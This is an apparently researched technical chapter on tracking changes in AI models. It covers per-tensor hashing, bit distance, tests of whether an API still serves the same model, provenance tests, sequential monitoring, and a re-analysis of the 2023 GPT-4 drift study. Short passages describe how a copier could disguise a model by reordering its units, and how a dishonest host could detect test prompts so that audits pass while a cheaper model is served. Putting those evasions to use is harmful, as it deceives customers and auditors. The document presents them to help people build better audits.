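Comparing weight files by hash wrongly shows a change when someone only repackages a model. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, found that safetensors and GGUF files accounted for over 90% of the model storage on Hugging Face in 2025. Older models often use `.bin` files, and converting one to safetensors rearranges the file and changes its hash, even though every weight stays the same. Splitting a model into five files instead of three also gives new hashes. *TensorDex* (2026) points out that changing one byte changes a file's hash, so file-level hashes can't show what two versions still share.

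One remedy is to hash each tensor separately. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer, and a large model contains hundreds of them. The tracker computes each hash from the tensor's name, shape, number format and values, always in the same order. The hash doesn't depend on which file the tensor is in or where it is in that file.

Suppose Heron Mini has only four tensors and Larkfield publishes three more versions of it. In the table, invented two-character codes represent the hashes.

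| | Original | Converted and split into two files | Output layer retrained | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **File hash** | 71 | a4, 0e | f9 | 83 |
| **Input layer** | 3f | 3f | 3f | c8 |
| **Middle layer 1** | 9a | 9a | 9a | 17 |
| **Middle layer 2** | 52 | 52 | 52 | e4 |
| **Output layer** | d0 | d0 | 6b | 2a |

Someone comparing file hashes would log three new models. The tensor hashes show that the converted version has the same weights as the original in a different file format, and that retraining changed only the output layer. They can't be used to trace the quantised version to its source, because quantisation rounds nearly every number and so changes every hash. Quantisation can also change the model's answers, so a tracker should log it as a real change. To confirm that the quantised version came from Heron Mini, the tracker could quantise the original in the same way and compare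 the results.

Tensor hashes can still differ when the model hasn't changed. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, which converts exactly to a 32-bit format. The conversion changes every hash, unless the tracker first puts both versions in the same format. Some conversion tools also rename tensors or join several into one. Someone who wanted to disguise a copied model could also reorder the units inside its layers and adjust the connections to match. The model would compute the same function, but the tensors involved would have new hashes.

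### Measuring how close two models are

Matching tensor hashes are strong evidence of a shared origin, but related models often have none in common. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024) reports that, when the layers of 900 models were hashed, exact duplicates made up only 5.7% of the layers' total size. Fine-tuning can leave closely related models with few matching hashes because it often changes almost every weight slightly. Wang and colleagues classed more than 99% of the language models they examined on Hugging Face as fine-tuned versions of others.

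To find these relatives, Wang and colleagues propose a measure that does for weights roughly what Git's similarity score does for text. They line up the weights of two models with the same architecture and count how many bits differ. The bit distance is the average number of differing bits per weight:

D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) × Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ)

In this formula, n is the number of weights, wᵢ and ŵᵢ are the weights in position i of the two models, and H counts the bits in which they differ. Suppose two models have four weights each and differ in only one, which is 1 in the first model and 1.0078125 in the second. In BF16 the two values differ in a single bit, so D = 1/4 = 0.25. For any single weight, the bit count is only a rough guide to the size of the change, because the smaller change from 1 to 0.99609375 flips eight bits. Such jumps matter less when the count is averaged over billions of weights.

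Wang and colleagues used bit distance to group 311 models into families. They also compared individual weights and found that three models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B differed from it only slightly, with most differences close to zero. Three models from the Mistral 7B family differed from it far more, even though their architecture is almost identical to Llama's. The team's system stored identical tensors once and compressed the differences between related models, which reduced the storage needed for 1,742 randomly chosen models by 49.5%. Comparing file hashes had missed much of this overlap.

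A small bit distance means two models are probably related, but they may still behave differently, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers through small changes to many weights. The measure also compares weights position by position, so reordering a model's units would hide its relation to the original. A tracker can use bit distance to decide which models to compare, but has to test their replies before calling one a relabelled copy of the other.

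### What a hash of the weights leaves out

A hash of the weight files doesn't cover the rest of a served system, such as its system prompt, filters and tools.

Even a downloaded model has parts besides its weights that affect its answers. One is the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The developers of Yi-34B-Chat updated its template on Hugging Face on 10 November 2024. An edit like this gives the repository a new revision hash but leaves the hash of the weights unchanged. A tracker that stored only weight hashes would miss the change, while one that stored only revision hashes couldn't distinguish it from a corrected typo. Storing a hash for every file shows which part changed.

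System prompts are harder to identify by hash because the host may keep them outside the repository. Even on Replicate, equal hashes rule out a changed prompt only if the prompt is part of the hashed contents.

### How repositories change after publication

The repositories' histories show how often weights change while the name stays the same. Ajibode and colleagues counted 1,282,874 file changes in the 52,227 repositories they studied.

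| Type of file | Share of file changes | Share of models with such changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| Data and configuration | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Documentation | 10.7% | 25.8% |
| Code | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Other | 13.8% | 7.0% |

In the study's results, the 40.9% is the share of all file changes that affect weights, but the abstract describes it as the share of weight changes that names and documentation fail to reflect. Ajibode and colleagues also compare the 524,419 changes to weight files with the 3,471 models that have a version in their name. This overstates the problem, because replacing a model stored in ten files can count as ten changes. A fairer comparison counts only models. About 33% of them had weight changes, but fewer than 7% had a version number in their name. Even if every model with a version number had weight changes, at least 26% of all the models had weight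 changes but no version in their name.

A later study, *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), sorted about 17,000 whole Hugging Face commits from 904 popular models into 15 categories by purpose. Documentation for users made up 38.8%, the preparation of text for the model 16.6%, and the model's structure 14.4%. This last category included both updates to weight files, such as a commit titled "update pytorch model.bin", and changes to code, so the share of commits that updated weights is unclear.

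The 38.8% is an estimate of the share of commits that changed only documentation. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned most of the labels from commit titles and messages, and it agreed with human labels 78.8% of the time on Hugging Face. A commit that changed both the README and the weights could be put in either category. Documentation's share is much larger here than in the 2024 study, probably because one commit can change many files when it replaces a large model but only one when it corrects a README.

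### Copies on Hugging Face and GitHub

Many developers keep a model's training code on GitHub and its weights on Hugging Face, and don't always update the two together. The 2025 study grouped its 904 models into 325 families, each with one GitHub repository, and compared commit dates on the two sites in two-week periods. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped only some of the time, and work often continued on one after it had stopped on the other. On average, changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face 15.82 days later.

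The Hugging Face repository for `cahya/bert-base-indonesian-522M`, an Indonesian language model, opened on 23 June 2020 and then had no commits until 22 September. During that gap, in July and August, the model's developer updated the model card on GitHub, corrected model names and changed the base model in the code. When work on Hugging Face resumed, the developer copied over only some of these updates.

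Ajibode and colleagues measured when commits happened, not whether the same change reached both sites, so the average delay doesn't show how many changes never reached the other site. They also kept only models with at least 10,000 downloads, because less popular ones often lacked training code, and neglected models may be further out of sync. Comparing file hashes can't resolve this when GitHub holds the code and Hugging Face the weights, since the two sites may have few files in common. A tracker that takes a model's description from GitHub and its weights from Hugging Face should therefore record the revision hash from both sites, or it may attach a new description to old weights.

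## Testing from outside whether the same model is being served

Customers can't hash the weights of a closed model, but they can send it prompts and study the replies. Suppose `heron-latest` answers differently in June than it did in January. Larkfield may have pointed the name to a different model, or the same model may have produced different words by chance. A two-sample test can help distinguish these explanations.

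*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this kind of test to language models. The tester collects replies to the same prompts, with the same settings, from two services or from one service at two times. The null hypothesis is that, for these prompts, both sets of replies come from one distribution. The tester calculates a number that grows as the two sets diverge, then estimates the p-value, which is how often an unchanged model would give a number at least that large. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

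The significance threshold sets the rate of false alarms. At 0.05, about one in twenty tests of an unchanged model will wrongly report a change. A test's power is the share of real changes it detects. If the power is low, the test will often miss a change even when the provider has swapped the model, so a negative result is weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

### Why an unchanged model gives different numbers

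Before picking each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. A log probability is the natural logarithm of P(i) at T = 1, so a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. A text reply shows only which token the model picked, while log probabilities also show how likely the other tokens were.

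A fixed model can return different log probabilities for the same prompt, though in theory they should be identical. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, the log probability of each token fluctuated around a steady average. One reason is that a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they go. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Successive requests may also go to different processors, with different hardware or software.

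Someone who recorded a change whenever two log probabilities differed would record one almost every hour, so the test has to account for these fluctuations.

### Tracking log probabilities

Log-probability tracking treats each one-token reply to "x" as a sample. The tester collects several replies in each of two periods, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens that the provider returns. Some tokens make the list in one reply but not in another. The tester fills each gap with the lowest value in the reply that lacks the token, since the missing value can't be higher than that. The next step is to average each token's values within each period and calculate

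S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens seen, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods.

Suppose Heron returns three tokens, with averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in January and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in June. The differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, so S = 0.42 / 3 = 0.14. To find out whether 0.14 is large for Heron, the tester runs a permutation test. With ten replies from each month, the tester pools all 20, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S each time. If the month makes no difference, random divisions should often give an S of at least 0.14. If only 3 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.003.

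Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts and found that the longest did only about one percentage point better than the prompt "x". To measure accuracy, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training the models a little further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They also ran null tests, which compare an unchanged model with itself to show how much apparent change is noise.

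They summarised the results as an AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | What the tester compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
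| Model equality testing | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices. They correspond to sending each method's prompts once an hour, so a test with ten replies on each side needs 20 hours of data.

Log-probability tracking was also the most sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas model equality testing did so only when about half were deleted. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model in the benchmark had 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the much larger models behind most commercial services.

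In the field, the 37 suspected changes fell on 29 of the 189 endpoints. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 years of combined tracking across its endpoints, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

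One of the 37 looks like a relabelling of tokens. On an endpoint run by the host Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Because S matches tokens by their text, it counts a renamed token as one token disappearing and another appearing. A tester can check for this by sorting each period's probabilities from highest to lowest and comparing the lists without the tokens' text.

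The method's main drawback is that it needs log probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, only 164 did. Access can also change without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made one-token probes impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

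### Comparing text alone

Gao and colleagues' test needs only text. It rests on a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar replies are within each set and between the sets:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

In this formula, p and p′ are replies from one service, q and q′ are replies from the other, E is an average over pairs, and k measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues had the most success when k counted the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two January replies match at 12 of 50 positions, two June replies also match at 12, and a January reply and a June reply match at 9. Then MMD = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model had not changed, the MMD would be close to zero. A permutation test can show whether a value of 6 would be unusual for an unchanged model.

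A stricter k, which counts only identical replies, would detect any difference given enough replies, but a small sample of long replies may contain no two that are identical. Counting matching positions can in principle miss some differences, but it finds common ones with far fewer replies. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of the swaps between some closely related Llama models.

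Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would flag one or two of 31, so most of the eleven differences must be real. Some hosts' replies differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's replies would have.

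Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark consists largely of tiny changes, so the low score of 0.670 there doesn't contradict these results. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test had power below 20% against quantised versions of smaller models, while Gao and colleagues reported good power against 8-bit and 4-bit versions. This conflict is harder to explain. Cai and colleagues calculated p-values by shuffling replies, which can reduce power, but Gao and colleagues got the same general pattern when they tried shuffling. Anyone who relies on a negative result should first check that the test detects a known change in a similar model.

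Partial changes are also hard to detect. If a host sends a share π of requests to another model, the average reply moves only π of the way towards that model, and MMD, a squared distance, is π² of what it would be if every request went there. Such mixtures can arise by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. At 16%, MMD would be about 2.6% (0.16²) of its value if the bugs had affected every request.

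Simpler checks on text do worse. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves and usually got the right family and developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or quantisation were correct. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama often made it answer that it was. They also trained classifiers to recognise models by their writing. In earlier work, such classifiers had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, but theirs scored about 50%, the same as guessing, when distinguishing a model from its quantised copy.

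A tester who can run a trusted copy of the model can also use that copy's token probabilities. In the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, the tester takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to see where the service's token ranks. If both run the same model, every rank should be equally likely. *AgentProv* (2026) extends MMD beyond text to the tools an AI agent chooses, counting two choices as similar only if they are identical and made in response to the same type of request.

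### Prompts that sit between two answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect changes from output text using far fewer tokens. They look for border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At a very low temperature, small changes in the weights strongly affect the output on these prompts. If two tokens' scores differ by d and the temperature is T, the odds between them are exp(d / T) to 1. A tie gives even odds, but at T = 0.001, a change that raises one score by just 0.01 shifts the odds to exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, so a model that used to vary between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

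Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and the fluctuations described above make them common. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers differ. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check takes only three answers per prompt.

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. With so few answers, this rule raises too many false alarms. If an unchanged model picks between two tokens with equal odds, all three answers will be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured how far each token's share of the answers had moved and averaged this over the five prompts. At the same odds, all five prompts would each give three identical answers only about once in 1,000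 checks.

The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. This benchmark included more models and a wider range of changes than the 2025 benchmark, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. That is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year across the 53 endpoints, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The sample is small and weighted towards the cheapest endpoints, so it doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

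In a separate, larger survey of 131 endpoints, the search for border inputs failed on 22%. On two Amazon endpoints, the service hid the model's reasoning, so the tester couldn't see the first token. Border inputs for one model are also almost useless for another, so after a real change the tester has to find new ones and start a new reference.

### Auditing services that resell models

A relay resells access to other companies' models, and customers can't see which model it uses, so it could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models asked to choose at random pick some options more often than others, and these options differ from one model to another.

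The tester collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the developer's own API and 50 from the relay. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts of each choice with those expected if both services had the same preferences, gives a p-value for each prompt. The tester then combines the five:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

A very small p-value makes its term in T very large, so one prompt that shows a difference can outweigh four that don't. With p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, T is about 63.5, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.005. A plain average of the five p-values would be 0.44, hiding the evidence from the first prompt.

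Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. In a closer study of four claimed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 for the reference answers. The 240 swaps were all between different models, so these results don't show how well the test detects a quantised copy of the claimed model.

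The audit often raises an alarm when the relay serves the right model with different settings. Under moderate changes, such as a system prompt asking for direct answers or a particular output format, the genuine DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits. Under minor changes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69%. An alarm caused by a hidden system prompt correctly shows that the served system differs, but it is not evidence that the relay swapped the model.

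Miao and colleagues can also estimate which model a relay is using by comparing its answers with stored answers from a list of candidates. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, they identified the right model 99.9% of the time, but that model was always on the list. When it isn't, the method still returns the closest candidate.

### Identical, derived or independent

When a developer releases a model under a new name, a tracker needs to know whether it is an old model renamed, a descendant of one or something unrelated. Suppose a tracker suspects that a new model, Osprey, is Heron 2. If a powerful equality test finds no difference between them, Osprey is probably Heron 2 under another name. If the test finds a difference, Osprey could still have Heron 2's weights with a new system prompt, or it could be a fine-tuned version of Heron 2. Provenance tests check for shared origin despite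 such differences.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another, based on how often the two give the same next token for random prompts. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so no fixed level of agreement is proof. The test therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that can't be its parents. Suppose Osprey is suspected of being derived from Heron 2, and agrees with it on 62% of 1,000 prompts but with the closest control on only 41%. The gap is more than nine standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The tester concludes that Osprey was derived from Heron 2 only if it agrees with Heron 2 significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

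On two collections of models from Hugging Face, with 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80% to 90% of the real descendants, and 90% to 95% of its claims of descent were correct. With more prompts, it found more descendants but also made more false claims, because it began to pick up weak similarities between unrelated models. The controls matter even more than the number of prompts, and with only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the claims were correct in the more varied collection. If the controls include no coding models, the ordinary resemblance between two coding models looks like descent.

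The method also depends on sending prompts in the same format to both models. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, retested it on 770 pairs of models. Its AUC was 0.556 when many suspects received their prompts through a chat template and some sources didn't, and 0.988 when all the models received plain prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Stemma, tests whether two models make the same mistakes. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model answers wrongly but confidently and consistently, and that an unrelated model usually answers differently. In one example, a fine-tuned relative of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the source's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10. Across the 770 pairs, the AUC was 0.967, and Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. It still worked when the suspect models had different system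 prompts or sampling settings, which makes it useful for checking a possible relabelling. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, a tracker that compared 100 new models with 50 unrelated older ones would get about 50 false matches from 5,000 comparisons.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, show that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. They look instead for traces of the order in which the original model saw its training data. Models tend to retain recent examples better, so a descendant should assign slightly higher probability to the examples the original saw later. If the developer shuffled the data at random, any match between that order and an independent model's probabilities is due to chance, so the test gives exact p-values. For more than 40 fine-tuned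 versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

The test also exposed a probable labelling error. The documentation of `pythia-2.8b-deduped`, which researchers often use to study training, states that its developers removed duplicates from the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model follows the order of the training data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The name and the documentation agreed, so a tracker comparing the two would have found nothing wrong.

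The accuracy figures below come from different tasks and can't rank the methods against each other.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported accuracy | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the service | AUC 0.915 | Services that withhold them or recognise the prompt "x" |
| Model equality testing | Text from both services | Median power 77.4% at a threshold of 0.05 | Very small changes; partial routing |
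| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | AUC 0.9 | Models without border inputs; hidden reasoning |
| Relay audit | Text, and a trusted service to compare | Over 99.5% right decisions for four models | Changed settings; relays that recognise the prompts |
| Next-token agreement | Text from the suspect, possible parents and controls | 90–95% of claims correct; 80–90% of descendants found | Poor controls; different prompt formats |
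| Stemma | The source's token scores; text from the suspect | 87.8% of related pairs found at 1% false positives | Weak models; suspects altered to answer the test questions differently |
| Training order | Training data in order; many queries to the suspect | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of over 40 descendants | Secret training data; heavy fine-tuning |

A host may learn to recognise any fixed set of test prompts. A dishonest host could then send those prompts to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Testers can make their prompts harder to recognise by changing them or drawing them from ordinary use, but they then need new reference replies.

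### False alarms in continuous monitoring

A threshold that works for a single test produces too many false alarms when a monitor repeats the test every hour. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints over 120 days, though not all of them for the whole period, and reported 37 changes. Their combined tracking time was 42.8 years, which would come to about 375,000 hourly tests. A threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 tests would produce about 375 false alarms even if no endpoint changed, about ten times the number of changes they reported.

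To expect only one false alarm in 544,320 tests, the threshold would have to be about 0.0000018. A permutation test with ten replies on each side can't produce a p-value that small. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 replies into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups gives the same S, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. More replies would solve this problem, but the test is still valid only if any reply could equally well have come from either period. If a server is busier by day than by night, the log probabilities may differ between periods even when the model hasn't changed.

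In the field, Chauvin and colleagues used a running baseline instead of p-values. Each hour, they calculated S between the latest 24 replies and the 24 before them, and compared it with the mean and standard deviation of the endpoint's recent S values, over a window of 100. They reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above the mean and also greater than 1.0, so a noisy endpoint had to change more than a quiet one to be flagged. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The 37 reported changes may therefore exclude many of the small ones that the method can detect in the laboratory, and may include an unknown number of false alarms.

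A running baseline can also miss a gradual change. If a host moves its traffic to a new model over two weeks, S might rise by only 0.1 from one day to the next, even though the total shift is 1.4. A monitor can also compare each day with a fixed reference from before the move, which would reveal the change.

Sequential tests are designed for data that arrive over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for the first moment when a running statistic crosses a limit. Lowering the limit speeds up the detection of real changes but causes more false alarms. CUSUM, a classic sequential test, adds up evidence of change, resets to zero whenever the total would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches the limit. Several small shifts in the same direction can therefore trigger an alarm even if none would alone.

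Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar and sets the bets so that, if the claim is true, they neither gain nor lose on average. As *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) explains, a tester who raises an alarm when the total first reaches 1/α dollars has a false-alarm probability of at most α, however often they check.

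Suppose Heron answers a border input with A or B equally often, and the tester bets that it now gives A 90% of the time. Each A multiplies the tester's money by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If Heron hasn't changed, the average multiplier is (1.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 1. Twelve A's in a row would turn $1 into about $1,157, enough to raise an alarm at α = 0.001. If each of 189 endpoints had its own bet with that limit, the expected number of false alarms over the whole period would be at most 0.19, instead of 544.

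This protection delays the alarm if the model changes after a long period without change. During that period, the tester loses most of the money, because a B costs more than an A wins back, and must recover the losses before the alarm can go off. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting, but it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

*Who Drifted* (2026) compared three detectors on scores from AI systems that grade other models' answers. A common method, which repeats an ordinary test on recent scores without correction, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged series from one dataset and 67% from the other. A detector related to CUSUM, tuned on earlier data, reduced these rates to 8% and 3%, but caught a subtle real change in only 8% and 40% of runs. The betting method kept false alarms within its limit without tuning, and detected changes faster than the tuned detector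 wherever the tuned detector worked. The same problem with repeated tests applies to log probabilities, although this study used grading scores.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the replies, or the probabilities behind them, have changed, but not why. New weights, a new system prompt, different hardware or an altered tokenizer can each trigger one. To narrow down the cause, a monitor can check whether other hosts of the same model changed at the same time and whether the provider's changelog has a matching entry.

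The size of the statistic doesn't measure how important a change is. The border-input method has an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning, which most users would probably never notice. A new rule against answering certain medical questions could matter much more to users but leave the reply to "x" almost unchanged. To find out whether accuracy or refusals have changed, testers need to test those behaviours directly, preferably with the same questions before and after.

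## Deciding whether a difference in behaviour is real and what it means

### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a widely shared study seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including mathematics, programming, sensitive questions, opinion polls and a medical exam. OpenAI offered both versions side by side as snapshots, so the study measured how much a customer's results would differ after switching from one to the other. It didn't uncover a silent change.

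The most striking result in the study's first version was that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only their usual guess had changed.

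Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite, consistent with the critics' findings.

The March score of 84.0% may be due in large part to easy numbers rather than real skill. The team drew its composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by leaving out composites with a factor below 30.

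The programming test had a different flaw. Chen and colleagues sent each model's answers to 50 easy problems straight to an automatic checker, which accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had only added text around its code, such as the marks that format code in a chat window. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers were correct. The difference is nine problems out of 50, which is too few to establish an improvement, but there is no sign of a collapse.

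### Lost ability and changed habit

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that capability and behaviour are different. A capability is something a model can do if the prompt brings it out, while behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. A tester can often tell them apart by changing the prompt or the scoring. Removing the extra text restored GPT-4's programming score, so the change was in its formatting behaviour.

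A habit also changed in the prime-number test. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but GPT-4's June version left out the reasoning and gave only an answer. Its replies averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. That gap is about 9 points, compared with 33 when the prompt included the instruction.

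The June version might still have been able to reason through the problem with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later wrote that they saw no evidence of lost capability, though slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. They expected abilities to last because developers create them in a long first stage of training and don't repeat that stage, while later fine-tuning mostly shapes behaviour. But they also noted that fine-tuning can suppress an ability. A test with several prompts would be stronger evidence than an expectation about training.

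The distinction may not matter to a customer whose software relies on one prompt. The June version of GPT-4 would have broken any program that ran its code directly, however good the code was. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this and argued that such shifts make it hard to build reliable products.

The study still shows large changes in behaviour, and some of its comparisons include a null test, which runs the same version twice. GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27% of opinion-poll questions between March and June, but only 2.8% of answers differed between two runs of the March version, and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often said it had no personal opinions instead of answering. A tracker can log these as changes in behaviour, along with the prompts that revealed them, without claiming that either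 model became less capable.

### Comparing answers question by question

A smaller change in a score needs a statistical test, and the usual way of comparing two scores ignores much of the evidence. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a form of McNemar's test, which takes into account that both versions of the model answered the same questions.

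Suppose Heron answers 1,000 questions in January and again in June.

| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in January** | 460 | 60 |
| **Wrong in January** | 40 | 440 |

Its score fell from 52% to 50%. On 900 questions the result was the same both times, so they give no evidence about whether Heron got better or worse. The other 100 flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If Heron were equally good in both months, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses:

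p = [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 flips went from right to wrong.

Because both scores came from the same questions, they can be compared question by question, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. The standard error is the typical size of a chance error in the measured difference. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would raise it to about 2.2 points, because the calculation would then allow for the possibility that June's questions happened to be harder. A fall of 2 points would then be unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.19.

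The 0.03 comes from a one-sided test for a decline. That suits an engineer who wants to know whether a cheaper version of a model is worse. Someone tracking change in either direction should double the p-value, which gives 0.057 here. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores would overstate the evidence by reporting half the correct p-value.

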